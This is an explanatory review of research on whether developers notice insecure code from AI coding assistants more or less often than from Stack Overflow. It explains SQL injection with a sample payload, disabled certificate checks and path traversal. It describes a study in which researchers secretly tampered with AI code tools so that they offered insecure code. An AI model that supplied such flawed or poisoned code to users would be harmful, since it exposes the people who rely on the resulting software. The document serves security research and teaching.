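# Do Developers Catch Insecure Code from AI Assistants Better than from Forums?

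## What it means to catch insecure code, and how the two sources can be compared

For years, programmers who needed help with a piece of code usually turned to Stack Overflow, a forum where people post problems and others reply, often with a few lines of code to copy. It holds more than 24 million questions and 36 million answers, according to *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025). AI assistants now provide much of the same help, producing code from a request in plain language or completing it as the programmer types. GitHub Copilot, one of the best known, had passed 20 million users by mid-2025, according to *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026). Both sources supply some code with security flaws. Whether developers notice those flaws more often in AI code than in forum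 code is a narrower question than which source supplies safer code, and the two are easy to confuse.

### A query that works until someone types a quotation mark

Suppose a shop's website lets customers search their own orders. The orders sit in a database, and the program retrieves them with SQL, the standard language for database queries. The developer has found a snippet that builds the query by joining strings: some fixed text, the customer's login name, and whatever the customer typed into the search box. When Maria searches for a lamp, the database receives this:

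`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'maria' AND product = 'lamp'`

Back come Maria's lamp orders. The developer tries a few more products, gets the right rows each time, and moves on.

Then someone logged in as Maria types `lamp' OR 'a'='a` into the box. The quotation mark after "lamp" closes the product name early, and the database reads the rest of the input as part of the command:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'maria' AND product = 'lamp' OR 'a'='a'`

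SQL evaluates AND before OR, and 'a' always equals 'a', so the condition holds for every row in the table. This attack, called SQL injection, lets the visitor see every customer's orders. The example adapts one from *CWE-89*, the entry for this flaw in MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software weakness types. Other inputs can delete a whole table, as the University of Wisconsin–Madison textbook chapter *SQL Injection Attacks* (2025) shows.

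The repair takes a minute and consists of using a prepared statement, or parameterised query. This has a question mark where the customer's text would go, and the program passes the text separately, so the database never parses it as a command. Databases have offered this for more than 20 years, but CIRCL's *CWE-89* page, part of a Luxembourg vulnerability database, lists 28,532 vulnerabilities of this type. Ordinary testing does little to reveal the flaw, because the insecure query behaves correctly for any input without a single quotation mark. A search for "child's chair" would cause an error, but the developer might think it was only a problem with apostrophes and miss the security flaw.

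The joined query is an insecure snippet, meaning code from a forum or an AI tool that would create a security flaw if a developer used it unchanged.

### Three chances to stop it

Developers first choose a source, and that choice affects how much insecure code there is to catch. Each source has a supply rate, the share of the code it offers that is insecure before any developer has judged it. Developers who move to a source with a lower supply rate will meet fewer insecure snippets, even if they notice no flaws. Many developers have changed sources. Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, interviewed 27 software professionals, and about half said they used AI assistants in place of search engines and communities like Stack Overflow.

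Adoption means that a developer puts a snippet or suggestion into their own code, changed or unchanged. In an experiment by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), reported in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, one task was to write a function that adds a student's name and age to a database table. A participant gave the request to an assistant, received a query made by joining strings, which can allow SQL injection, and copied it into the editor. Makers of AI tools often report an acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that developers take, but this rate doesn't measure how closely developers read the suggestions first, or whether they read them at all.

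In code review, the last of the three, someone other than the author reads a proposed change before it joins the main code. On sites such as GitHub, the author submits the change as a pull request, which the project merges if a reviewer accepts it. The merge rate is the share of closed pull requests that projects accepted. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, describe review as a judgement made with incomplete information and limited time, in which the author's track record counts alongside the code. Coding agents are AI systems that plan, write and test whole changes with little step-by-step direction, and some open pull requests themselves. If nobody reads the agent's code before it is submitted, there is no check at adoption, and the reviewer is the first person to see the query.

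Software can help at adoption and at review. A static analyser searches code for known flaw patterns without running it, and it can find queries built by joining strings. GitHub's *CodeQL documentation*, which covers one such analyser, recommends prepared statements or query parameters instead. These tools also carry a risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or its lack of warnings, and to discount evidence against it. A developer shows this bias by taking the absence of a warning as proof that a query is safe.

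The catch rate is the share of insecure snippets seen by a developer or reviewer that they reject or repair because they noticed the flaw. If a developer rejects the joined query only because it calls the wrong database library, that removes the flaw but doesn't count as a catch, since the flaw wasn't the reason for the rejection.

### The arithmetic of propagation

Propagation is the passage of an insecure snippet from its source, through adoption and review, into software that people use. A simple product describes it:

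insecure snippets shipped = snippets used × supply rate × (1 − catch rate at adoption) × (1 − catch rate at review)

In the invented figures below, "snippets used" counts every snippet a developer takes from a source, before any check. The forum has the worse supply rate, but its users catch 20% of insecure snippets at adoption, while the assistant's users catch 10%. Reviewers catch 30% of the remaining insecure snippets in every case.

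| | Forum | AI assistant | AI assistant, twice the snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets used | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Insecure as supplied | 45 | 30 | 60 |
| Insecure after adoption | 36 | 27 | 54 |
| Insecure after review | about 25 | about 19 | about 38 |

Per snippet, the assistant's users end up with less insecure code than the forum's users, even though they catch flaws half as often. With these numbers, carelessness at adoption could not reverse that result, because a developer who caught nothing would let 30 insecure snippets through to review, still fewer than the forum's 36. But more insecure code ships in total once the assistant leads developers to use about a third more snippets than they took from the forum. A team can therefore catch a smaller share of flaws and use safer snippets, yet still ship more flaws to users.

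The formula leaves out several complications. Flaws that survive the author's reading are probably harder to see, so the reviewer's catch rate depends on what the author has already removed. A developer who rejects a snippet usually looks for another, which may also be insecure. When an agent writes a whole change at once, it is not obvious what to count as a snippet. The formula is still good enough for identifying which quantity a given study has measured.

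### Flaws, noticing and belief

Most studies of AI code and security count flaws in the finished program. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review of this research, found that security was among the most studied outcomes after correctness, and it lists vulnerabilities, weaknesses and insecure practices in the code as the measures. Counting flaws is the right way to judge how safe the software is, but a poor way to judge how well developers catch insecure code, because the count depends on both the supply rate and the catch rate. The 27 insecure snippets left after adoption in the invented example could result from a supply rate of 30% and a catch rate of 10%, or from a supply rate of 45% and a catch rate of 40%.

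The same difficulty affects the database task in the experiment by Perry and colleagues. They report that 36% of the participants with an assistant wrote code open to SQL injection, against 7% of those without. However, their results table puts 21% of the second group's answers in the insecure category, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The percentages are also consistent with several explanations. The assistant may have supplied queries built by joining strings more often than the web did, or its users may have read the code less closely or skipped a search that would have turned up prepared statements. Both groups could use the whole internet, so the experiment did not compare an assistant with a forum.

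Whether a developer noticed a flaw is harder to observe. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, had professional engineers think aloud while they coded with an AI tool, which lets a researcher hear when someone spots a problem and see what they do next. The method is slow, and their sample was 15 people. It can also miss cases where a developer notices a flaw and fixes it without mentioning it.

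It is easier to record whether developers believe their code is secure. Mousavi and colleagues gave 44 professional developers two programming tasks, one with Copilot and one without, and after each asked how far they agreed that they had solved it securely. No solution was fully secure, yet on the simpler task only four of the 44 disagreed. The researchers treated disagreement as recognition that the code was insecure. This is reasonable but generous, because a developer can have a vague doubt about a program without being able to point to the faulty line. A developer can also fix one flaw, feel confident, and overlook the next.

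What researchers tell participants can also affect the results. A security instruction is an explicit request to make the code secure or look for security flaws. Mousavi and colleagues came close to giving one when they told participants that the solutions would be evaluated for security as well as correctness. Few developers get such a reminder in their ordinary work, so results obtained this way probably overstate how much attention developers normally pay to security.

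### Three answers, and an experiment that could decide between them

One answer is that developers catch fewer flaws when an AI supplies the code. Another is that the source makes little difference, because developers miss most security flaws wherever the code comes from. A third is that assistants leave developers with safer code than forums did, whether or not developers' vigilance has changed. The third answer concerns the whole product in the formula, and it could be true alongside either of the others.

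To compare how well developers catch insecure code from each source, researchers would have to keep the code the same and change only its apparent source. They would show developers one insecure snippet, say the joined query, labelled at random as a Stack Overflow answer or an AI assistant's output. How often each source supplies insecure code would then not affect the result. Each developer would use, change or reject the snippet and give a reason, which would show whether they noticed the flaw or avoided it by luck. The test would also need secure snippets, to identify developers who get a perfect catch rate by rejecting everything. Giving half the participants a security instruction would show whether a reminder closes any gap between the two sources.

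A forum answer appears with votes, comments and rival answers, while an assistant's code often appears directly in the editor. An experiment that removes these differences tests only whether developers respond to the code's stated source. Keeping them allows a comparison of the sources as developers encounter them, but researchers then cannot tell which feature caused a difference in the results. The forum side, at least, is fairly easy to simulate. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* had 91 participants rate snippets in a simulated version of the site, where the researchers controlled the answers' position, score and code comments.

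Several experiments have used parts of this design. The closest is *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), in which 385 participants accepted or rejected a proposed code revision labeled as human or AI. The researchers controlled whether the revision was correct. The label had no statistically supported effect, while more complex code led participants to accept more incorrect revisions. But the errors were not specifically security flaws, and a code review suggestion labeled as human differs from an anonymous forum answer.

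In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), 125 participants, mostly master's students, chose between two repairs for each of four real vulnerabilities. The researchers then told them that one repair came from a human and the other from an AI, although AI models had written both. There were signs that participants tended to switch to the supposedly human repair, though most ignored the information. This is evidence of a preference between two plausible repairs, but it does not show that anyone looked harder for a flaw.

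Two older comparisons include the forum itself but don't control the code participants see. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), 12 participants checked a ChatGPT answer and a human answer to the same Stack Overflow question without knowing which was which, so the study can compare the answers but not measure the effect of knowing their source. *Which is a better programming assistant?* (2023) compared the quality of code written by 23 participants using ChatGPT and 21 using Stack Overflow. The two groups worked from different material, so this study again can't separate the quality of the supplied code from participants' ability to catch its flaws.

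None of these experiments shows the same insecure snippet under a forum label and an AI label. Klemmer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was unclear how professionals scrutinise AI suggestions compared with advice from places like Stack Overflow, and most of the argument still rests on indirect evidence. A direct comparison would also need a large sample. By a standard calculation, a study needs about 200 independent judgements of insecure snippets under each label to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 20% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level. An experiment with 40 or 50 participants could easily miss a fall that large, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the source does not matter.

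## What developers did with insecure forum answers

Researchers spent much of the 2010s studying the insecure code that developers copied from Stack Overflow. Their work is the baseline for any claim that AI assistants have changed how careful developers are. Most of these studies measure how much insecure code the forum held and how much of that code ended up in software, so they show only indirectly how often developers caught it.

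### Four sources of help

In *You Get Where You're Looking for*, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2016) assigned 54 Android developers, 89% of them students, to one of four conditions: Stack Overflow only, the official Android documentation only, two books only, or the books plus any web resource they liked. Participants had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four tasks, such as storing a user's login name and password on the phone. A solution to that task was secure if other apps could not read the stored data. The researchers made sure that each source contained a secure solution to every task, and they did not mention security when introducing the study. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe the experiment again in a magazine article.

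Participants with Stack Overflow produced working code for 67% of the tasks, those with books for 66%, and those with the official documentation for only 40%. The researchers then graded the working solutions for security:

| Source | Working solutions | Secure | Insecure | Share secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 17 | 51% |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| Books | 37 | 27 | 10 | 73% |
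| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 3 | 86% |

People usually quote the last column, which makes the forum look much worse than the documentation. But the two groups were almost the same size, and each produced 18 secure solutions. The forum users also produced 17 insecure ones, while the documentation users left most of their remaining tasks unsolved. Outside a laboratory, a developer who can't get the documentation's approach to work will probably go and look somewhere else, quite possibly on Stack Overflow. (Copying isn't always the less secure choice, either: in some experiments on password storage, it helped.)

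The forum users don't seem to have paid less attention to security than the others. Participants thought aloud as they worked, and in 79% of the tasks they never mentioned security. Acar and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on this measure, or in whether participants said afterwards that they had considered security. What the groups read is a better explanation. Participants visited 41 relevant Stack Overflow threads, and 20 of these contained ready-to-copy code. Ten of the 20 had only insecure code, seven had only secure code, and three had both. Only three of the ten threads with only insecure code discussed the risks.

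About half of the threads with code contained no secure code, and about half of the forum group's working solutions were insecure. That is roughly what would happen if participants used whatever code they found and caught nothing. The numbers are small, though, and a catch rate of 25% would also fit them if participants had mostly encountered the insecure code in the three mixed threads.

Some participants noticed a flaw and used the code anyway. One said "I know this is a very bad idea" and then used the snippet. Another said that nobody should do this in a real app, but also used the code. Neither counts as a catch, because the flaw stayed in the code. The participants were not writing a real app, so it is unclear whether they would have done the same in one.

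### From the forum to 1.3 million apps

Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) searched free Android apps for code snippets from Stack Overflow. Their paper, *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, is the source of the most quoted figures on copied forum code. One kind of snippet dominates their results.

When an app opens an encrypted connection, the server presents a certificate to prove its identity, and code called a TrustManager checks it. A developer whose test server has a home-made certificate gets an error. Many forum posts contain a quick fix that replaces the TrustManager with one whose checking methods are empty. The error disappears because the app now accepts any certificate. If the developer ships this code in a banking app, someone who controls a café's Wi-Fi can carry out a man-in-the-middle attack, posing as the bank's server and reading what the customer sends.

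The researchers worked in four steps:

1. They took the Android posts from a March 2016 copy of Stack Overflow and kept the snippets that called security libraries. This left 3,834 distinct snippets.
2. Two reviewers labelled the 1,360 snippets that came from answers, and a third helped to settle disagreements. They called a snippet insecure only if it was clearly so, for example because it used an obsolete cipher, an encryption key written into the code, or an empty certificate check. If a snippet left the choice of cipher to the developer, they counted it as secure. They found 420 insecure snippets.
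3. They used these labels to train a classifier, which judged snippets by the words and symbols in them. In its best test it found 65 of 84 insecure snippets and wrongly flagged 7 of 188 secure ones. Applied to the whole collection, it marked 1,161 snippets (30%) as insecure.
4. They converted the snippets and 1,305,820 apps to a common format that records how data passes between instructions. They counted a match when the structures were at least 91% similar and the app's code contained all the snippet's constants and security-related method names.

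By this method, 15.4% of the apps contained security-related code from Stack Overflow, and 97.9% of those contained at least one insecure snippet.

The sample includes only apps where somebody had already used a snippet, so it leaves out developers who saw the insecure code and rejected it. The second figure therefore can't be read as a catch rate of about 2%. One snippet, an empty TrustManager, appeared in 180,388 of the 196,403 apps with insecure code. All the other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941 apps, or 3.4% of those searched.

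It is also not certain where that one snippet came from. Fischer and colleagues identified it by the names of its three methods, because empty methods have no structure to compare. Anyone who switches off the check this way ends up with the same three empty methods, whether they got the idea from Stack Overflow, a blog or a colleague. Most of the apps with insecure connection code matched snippets in questions (182,659 apps), and far fewer matched snippets in answers (22,040). People looking for a solution would normally copy an answer, so some of this code may have reached both the apps and the forum from somewhere else. The researchers concede that their method cannot prove origin, but they think Stack Overflow is very likely the source, partly because snippets with more views appeared in more apps.

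Even when an app does contain copied insecure code, the code may not be exploitable, because an attacker also needs a way to reach it and something to gain. A developer might use the empty TrustManager only for connections to a test server, or use a hard-coded key to encrypt data that nobody wants. Some encryption settings are weak only in certain circumstances. For example, the reviewers treated AES in CBC mode, which is common, as insecure between a client and a server but acceptable elsewhere. The danger of faulty certificate checks is well established, however. An earlier study cited by Fischer and colleagues found that 8% of 13,500 popular free Android apps were vulnerable to man-in-the-middle attacks.

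### Votes, comments and dates as warnings

If the votes, comments, dates and competing answers around forum code helped developers avoid insecure snippets, losing them would be a disadvantage of switching to an assistant.

Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, studied Java answers on Stack Overflow. They looked for security-related code that appeared on the site at least twice, in identical or similar form, and labelled it by hand as secure or insecure. Of the 1,429 answers containing such code, 644 (45%) were insecure. For code that sets up encrypted connections, 70% were insecure.

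Insecure answers had a higher average score than secure ones, 14 against 5, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a few very popular answers can pull up an average. Insecure answers did get significantly more views, though the effect was tiny. A randomly chosen insecure answer would have more views than a randomly chosen secure one about 55% of the time. The asker's choice of an "accepted" answer did not indicate whether it was secure, since 45% of accepted answers were insecure, the same as in the whole sample.

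Reputation, the points users earn when others vote for their posts, may have been slightly more useful than Chen and colleagues allow. They conclude that users cannot rely on it, because the typical difference in reputation between people who wrote secure answers and people who wrote insecure ones was negligible. They also report that 71 of 208 answers (34%) by "trusted users", who have at least 20,000 points, were insecure. By subtraction, the figure for everyone else was 47%. A developer who took code only from trusted users would have found fewer insecure snippets, although about one in three would still have been insecure.

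An answer's date helped a little in judging whether it was secure. Insecure answers outnumbered secure ones in 2008, 2009 and 2011, and secure answers were more common in the other years. Some old answers had been reasonable when posted and became insecure when researchers broke the methods they used. But at least 41% of each year's answers were insecure, so a recent date was little assurance that an answer was safe. Recommendations of MD5, a broken method for computing a digital fingerprint of data, peaked in 2014, two years after the Flame malware had exploited its weakness.

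Insecure code often appeared in more than one answer, so repetition was not a sign that code was safe. The largest group of matching insecure snippets appeared in 32 answers, all of which disabled certificate checks. One answer warned against using the code in a real product, six others had at least one comment about the vulnerability, and the remaining 25 had no warning. Comparing answers can help only if the reader knows what to look for. Some secure and insecure versions differed only in a single setting, such as "AES/CFB" instead of "AES/ECB".

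Warnings in comments had little visible effect on copying. Fischer and colleagues found that insecure snippets with warnings turned up in apps more often than those without, and the empty TrustManager had warnings too. Popular posts attract both more copying and more people who might comment on their flaws, so this finding doesn't mean that warnings encourage copying. The warnings could have put off many readers without changing the overall pattern.

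Chen and colleagues' study has a similar limitation, because it compared all the secure answers with all the insecure ones, while a developer usually chooses among answers to one question. Scores vary greatly between questions because some problems are much more common than others. The secure answer may therefore tend to score higher within a thread even if scores don't correlate with security across the whole site. The results are good evidence that a high score doesn't make an answer safe, but weaker evidence that votes never helped developers choose a secure one.

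### C++ snippets on GitHub

Code that developers credit to Stack Overflow is easier to trace. In *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples*, Verdi, Sami and colleagues (2019) started with answers whose URLs appeared in GitHub files. After grouping duplicates, they read all 2,056 distinct snippets from 1,325 answers and found 99 vulnerable snippets in 69 answers.

This is only about 5% of the answers, against 45% in the Java study. The rates differ because Chen and colleagues looked only at security code, where it is easy to go wrong, while Verdi and colleagues looked at C++ answers on any subject. The three reviewers of the C++ code had taken a postgraduate course in secure programming, but before discussion their agreement on flaws was only 0.26, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If trained reviewers who are looking for flaws disagree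 this much, an ordinary developer in a hurry will presumably miss many of them.

One of the vulnerable snippets generates a random string by picking characters from a list of 62 letters and digits. C++ stores an invisible "end of string" marker after the last character in the list, and the snippet counts the marker as a 63rd character, so each pick has a 1 in 63 chance of ending the string early. If a program uses this to create ten-character passwords, about 15% of them will be too short, and a few will be empty. A developer who runs it several times may well see nothing wrong. Two comments under the answer pointed out a vulnerability.

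Verdi and colleagues then examined 287 GitHub files that appeared to contain copies of the vulnerable snippets. Developers had corrected the flaw in 34 files (12%), and it remained in the rest. That percentage is the closest figure in this research to a catch rate for forum code.

The researchers also reported 174 flaws to the affected projects and got 15 replies. Nobody disputed the findings, but only two said they had fixed the problem. Eight chose to leave the code alone because they did not expect to expose it online. Some of those developers may have been right, though code written for private use can end up in a public service.

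### Corrections that never reach the copies

Stack Overflow users can edit an answer to remove a flaw, but the edit doesn't fix code that developers have already copied. Those developers get no notice of the change, unlike developers who use a software library through a tool that reports updates.

*Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution on Open-Source Software Security* (Jallow, Schilling and colleagues, 2024) describes an insecure snippet in Solr, a popular search program from the Apache Software Foundation. The snippet processes XML, a common format for structured data. XML files can contain an instruction to load another file, and if the program follows it, an attacker can read confidential files on the server. A version with this flaw appeared on Stack Overflow in February 2011 and entered Solr's code in January 2012. The Stack Overflow answer was fixed in March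 2021, after a commenter pointed out the problem. When the researchers checked, Solr still had the old version.

To find out how common this is, they compared the histories of 1.5 million snippets with the code of 11,479 popular GitHub projects. They found 4,755 snippet versions in the projects, and 51% were out of date. The share for all copied code would be lower, because they left out snippets that nobody ever edited. They found no sign that any project had updated a copy after the original changed. Most edits had nothing to do with security, but 43 projects were missing a fix for a vulnerability or other bug.

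The researchers could reconstruct the timing in 29 cases where a Stack Overflow comment had identified the flaw. In 17 of them, the developer copied the code before anyone posted a warning. The warning came nearly three years later on average, so reading the comments would not have helped. In the other 12, the warning had been up for an average of 495 days when the developer copied the code. The developers may not have read it, may have ignored it, or may have found the same code somewhere else. These 12 cases don't show how often developers catch insecure code, because the data leaves out anyone who heeded the warning and avoided the code.

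When Jallow and colleagues notified the maintainers of the 43 projects, 33 projects provided a fix, a far better response than Verdi and colleagues got. The projects were popular and mostly active, and for the security flaws, Jallow's team contacted maintainers directly instead of having a script post the reports. The high fix rate suggests that in well-run projects, insecure copies survive mainly because nobody knows about them.

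The supply of insecure code also changes. In *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, Jallow and Bugiel (2025) repeated six earlier studies with newer Stack Overflow data, and four gave significantly different results. In C and C++, for example, the proportion of vulnerable snippets had risen. Results were stable for the two studies of Java cryptography, including the 2017 work by Fischer and colleagues. Jallow and Bugiel suggest that few users have the specialist knowledge needed to correct such code. They also found that the share of comments about security had steadily increased, so recent forum users may have had more warnings than those in the older studies.

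### How often developers caught the flaws

The 12% from Verdi and colleagues is only a rough measure of how often developers notice insecure code, and it may be too high. A developer may have fixed a flaw while rewriting the code for another reason, or someone else may have found it years later. The sample also includes only people who credited Stack Overflow in their code, and they may be more careful than those who don't. Because the researchers looked at finished files, their figure also includes flaws that a reviewer caught after the developer missed them.

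The catch rate could also be much too low, because it leaves out everyone who spotted the flaw and didn't copy the code. If, for each of the 287 copies, one other developer had recognised the problem and closed the page, the catch rate would be 56%. The 1,325 answers in the study averaged more than 95,000 views each, while the 69 vulnerable ones are cited in 2,859 GitHub files, or about 41 per answer. Most readers left no trace, and nobody knows how many of them left because they had noticed something wrong.

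The experiment by Acar and colleagues avoids this problem because the researchers watched both people who copied and people who didn't. It suggests a low catch rate, between zero and perhaps a quarter, but it produced only a few dozen working solutions, from participants who were mostly students. The researchers also did not record what each person did with each insecure snippet they saw. Later work on the forum added warnings or moved safer answers up the search results, so it tested remedies more than it measured ordinary behaviour.

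It seems most likely that developers caught few of the insecure snippets they found on forums, which limits how much damage a further loss of vigilance could do. If they caught 12%, 88 of every 100 got through. If users of an AI assistant caught none, all 100 would get through, an increase of about 14%. An assistant that supplied insecure snippets somewhat less often than forums would offset that increase. If forum users instead caught 56%, a drop to zero would more than double the number of insecure snippets that got through.

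## The case that developers catch less when an AI supplies the code

Suppose the developer building the shop's order search searches Stack Overflow and finds several threads. The code uses someone else's table names, so the developer has to read it at least closely enough to change them. One answer builds the query by joining strings, another uses a prepared statement, and someone may have left a comment about SQL injection. Plenty of developers will copy the joined query anyway, but they have had a few chances to wonder why the answers differ.

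An AI assistant removes most of those chances to catch a flaw. The developer describes the search box in a sentence and gets a clear explanation and one query that works the first time, with the right table names and in the same style as the rest of the file. Because the code already fits, the developer has less reason to read it, and there are no rival answers to compare it with or comments pointing out problems. This is the best reason to expect developers to catch fewer flaws in AI code, and it applies even to those who know what SQL injection is.

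Bappy and colleagues suggest that showing a single "best" answer may suppress the critical evaluation that a security review needs. They cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2024), in which people relied less on an AI after it gave them several, possibly contradictory, answers. They also point to older research on automation, which found that people trust a tool more as it gets better on average, so its occasional failures become harder to notice.

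### How different the answers really are

Some evidence suggests that AI answers contain fewer signs of doubt. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, by Kabir and three co-authors, compared the wording of 2,000 ChatGPT answers with that of human answers to the same Stack Overflow questions. ChatGPT used tentative words such as "perhaps" about 10% less often, and words such as "should" and "would" 36% less often. It used words of certainty, such as "always", about as often as people did, so its confident tone came mainly from leaving out doubts. People also warned of risks and side effects more often in their answers.

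The other half of the argument, that the developer sees only one answer, has weaker support. ChatGPT often listed several solutions where the accepted forum answer gave one, and users of completion tools can also look at alternatives. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* summarises a study of 17,048 Copilot solutions to programming puzzles, which recommends inspecting four or five solutions for common tasks. However, that study measured correctness, not security, and all five might contain the same security flaw. Alternatives from one model also come without the criticism that forum users give each other's answers.

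Developers may also have lost less than it seems. In the 2016 experiment by Acar and colleagues, few threads contained both secure and insecure code, so comparing answers within a thread would seldom have helped. Comparing threads would have helped more, if the developer kept searching after finding code that worked.

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people, and only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI code before running it. Those who read more carefully were less likely to accept an answer because it sounded confident, with a correlation of −0.62 on a scale from −1 to 1. Confident answers may discourage careful reading, or careful people may be less swayed by them. The results don't include a comparable figure for forum code, which developers may well skim too.

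Bappy and colleagues watched 14 engineers code with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, just after interviewing them about security. None mentioned security in their first prompt, and only two dealt with a security problem that the task had not pointed out. One noticed that the AI's code for editing a profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, and its answer included one he hadn't thought of, so the tool was partly responsible for that catch. Another participant said, "I become lazy with AI tools".

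The remaining 12 are 86% of the group. In Acar's experiment, conducted years before AI coding assistants existed, there were 79% of tasks in which participants never mentioned security. The two studies measured different things, but they give no sign that developers used to be much more alert.

### An experiment with an early Codex

The best-known evidence that assistants make code less secure comes from Perry and colleagues, who first released their results in 2022. They randomly gave some participants an assistant that ran on codex-davinci-002, an early version of OpenAI's code-writing model Codex. It was primitive by today's standards and often produced JavaScript or Go when participants asked for C. Of the 47 participants in the final analysis, 33 had the assistant and 14 did not. About 85% were students. Everyone could search the web and install any library.

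The researchers analysed five tasks and graded each answer for security. The table shows the percentages of answers they judged fully secure and clearly insecure, calculated from the paper's detailed breakdown. Most of the rest were partly secure or did not run.

| Task | Secure, with assistant | Secure, without | Insecure, with assistant | Insecure, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% | 52% | 14% |
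| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% | 73% | 50% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | 36% | 21% |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% | 14% | 33% | 43% |

People who used the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks. According to the paper's summary, they wrote "significantly less secure code", but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. When the researchers combined the tasks and adjusted for participants' experience and security training, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with the assistant. The p-value was 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The assistant had no significant effect on any individual task after correction for multiple tests, although some narrower comparisons were significant, such as the share of insecure encryption answers. The comparison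 group had only 14 people, so one person's answer changes that group's result on a task by about seven percentage points.

The file task shows how the assistant could have affected vigilance. Participants had to write a function that opened only files in a folder called `/safedir`. One participant asked the assistant for a function that opens a file, then asked it to refuse anything outside the folder. The new version checked whether the path began with `/safedir`, and the participant accepted it. But `/safedir/../private.txt` passes that check and leads to a file outside the folder, because the two dots mean "go up one level".

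The secure approach is to work out the file's real location before checking it. Participants who did this generally knew about it already or found it while searching the web. Perry and colleagues suggest that people with an assistant may have been less likely to search. If so, they received a flawed check from the assistant and were also less likely to find the pages that would have shown them the flaw.

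Two of the researchers watched the screen recordings to trace the assistant group's mistakes. The assistant contributed to SQL injection flaws for 30% of that group, while 6% introduced the flaw without its help. For simple, easily broken ciphers, the figures were 36% and 6%. Most of these flaws therefore involved the AI's code and went uncorrected, which is consistent with developers catching little.

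However, the paper doesn't report how many insecure suggestions participants saw and rejected, or how much insecure code the other group found on the web and rejected, so a catch rate can't be calculated for either group. Of the assistant group's secure answers, 87% differed considerably from the closest AI output. Some of the participants who wrote these answers had presumably fixed a flaw in the AI's code, while others may have ignored the suggestion and written their own.

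Participants knew they were solving "security-related" problems, yet only 1% of their prompts mentioned security or safety. On the database task, those with security experience copied 7% of the assistant's outputs, compared with 25% for everyone else. The two groups' rates were almost the same on the signing task.

### Feeling safe with unsafe code

Perry and colleagues also found that on every task, people with the assistant were more likely on average to think their answer was secure than people without it. This is the most worrying result for future vigilance, because developers who believe their code is secure have little reason to check it again.

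Some of the figures behind it come from very few people, though. Among people who gave insecure answers to the encryption task, average agreement with "I think I solved this task securely" was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without, but the 2.0 is an average of only two people's ratings. The researchers also found that participants who trusted the AI more tended to write less secure code. On the file task, the average trust rating was 4.0 for those with insecure answers and 1.5 for those with secure ones, but only four people with the assistant solved that task securely.

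Experiments have also produced conflicting results about the effect on security. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, call the findings "fragmented". They contrast Perry's results with those of Sandoval and colleagues, who found that an assistant did not make novice programmers' code less secure. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Sandoval's participants wrote in C, which was also the exception in Perry's experiment.

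### Thirty professionals and two unreliable tools

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) came closer to measuring how often developers catch flaws in AI code. The researchers recruited 30 professionals from three companies, with an average of 10 years' programming experience, and split them into three groups of ten. The first group had a code-generation tool that, like ChatGPT, wrote code from a description. The second had a code-completion tool that suggested the next piece of a line as they typed. The third had no AI tool and searched the web. Without telling the participants, the researchers had tampered with both AI tools so that they offered insecure code for the tasks.

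The three tasks had four possible flaws. In the first, participants had to encrypt social security numbers. They might write the encryption key into the program, where anyone with access to the code can read it, or choose a weak cipher mode that turns identical blocks of data into identical encrypted blocks, which leaves patterns visible. The second task involved a database query that could be open to SQL injection. In the third, the program had to look up a website's internet address by running a system command. If it passes along whatever the user types, an attacker can add their own commands, which is called command injection.

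| Flaw in the finished code | Code generation | Code completion | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key written into the code | 100% | 80% | 44.4% |
| Weak cipher mode | 80% | 30% | 11.1% |
| SQL injection | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Command injection | 70% | 50% | 20% |

(One person without a tool failed to finish the encryption task, so two of the percentages are out of nine.)

People with the code-generation tool mostly skimmed its code, checked that it worked, and submitted it. With ten participants and four flaws, there were 40 chances to avoid using the tool's insecure code, and they used it 33 times. The other seven cases involved three people, and not all were catches:

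- One developer rejected the tool's code for the encryption and address tasks, which accounts for three cases. He said he wasn't sure that the tool was reliable, and he seems to have been worried about whether the code would work. He wrote his own encryption code and put the key in it.
- Another replaced the weak cipher mode with a stronger one. She didn't use the tool at all for the address task, so she never saw its insecure suggestion.
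- The third fixed the SQL query and added a filter against command injection. He had also tried to generate a random key, but ran into errors, ran short of time, and went back to the tool's fixed key.

That makes at most three catches out of 39 insecure suggestions, or about 8%. One is doubtful. The researchers counted the filter as secure, but the version printed in the paper blocks only two characters, and an attacker could use others.

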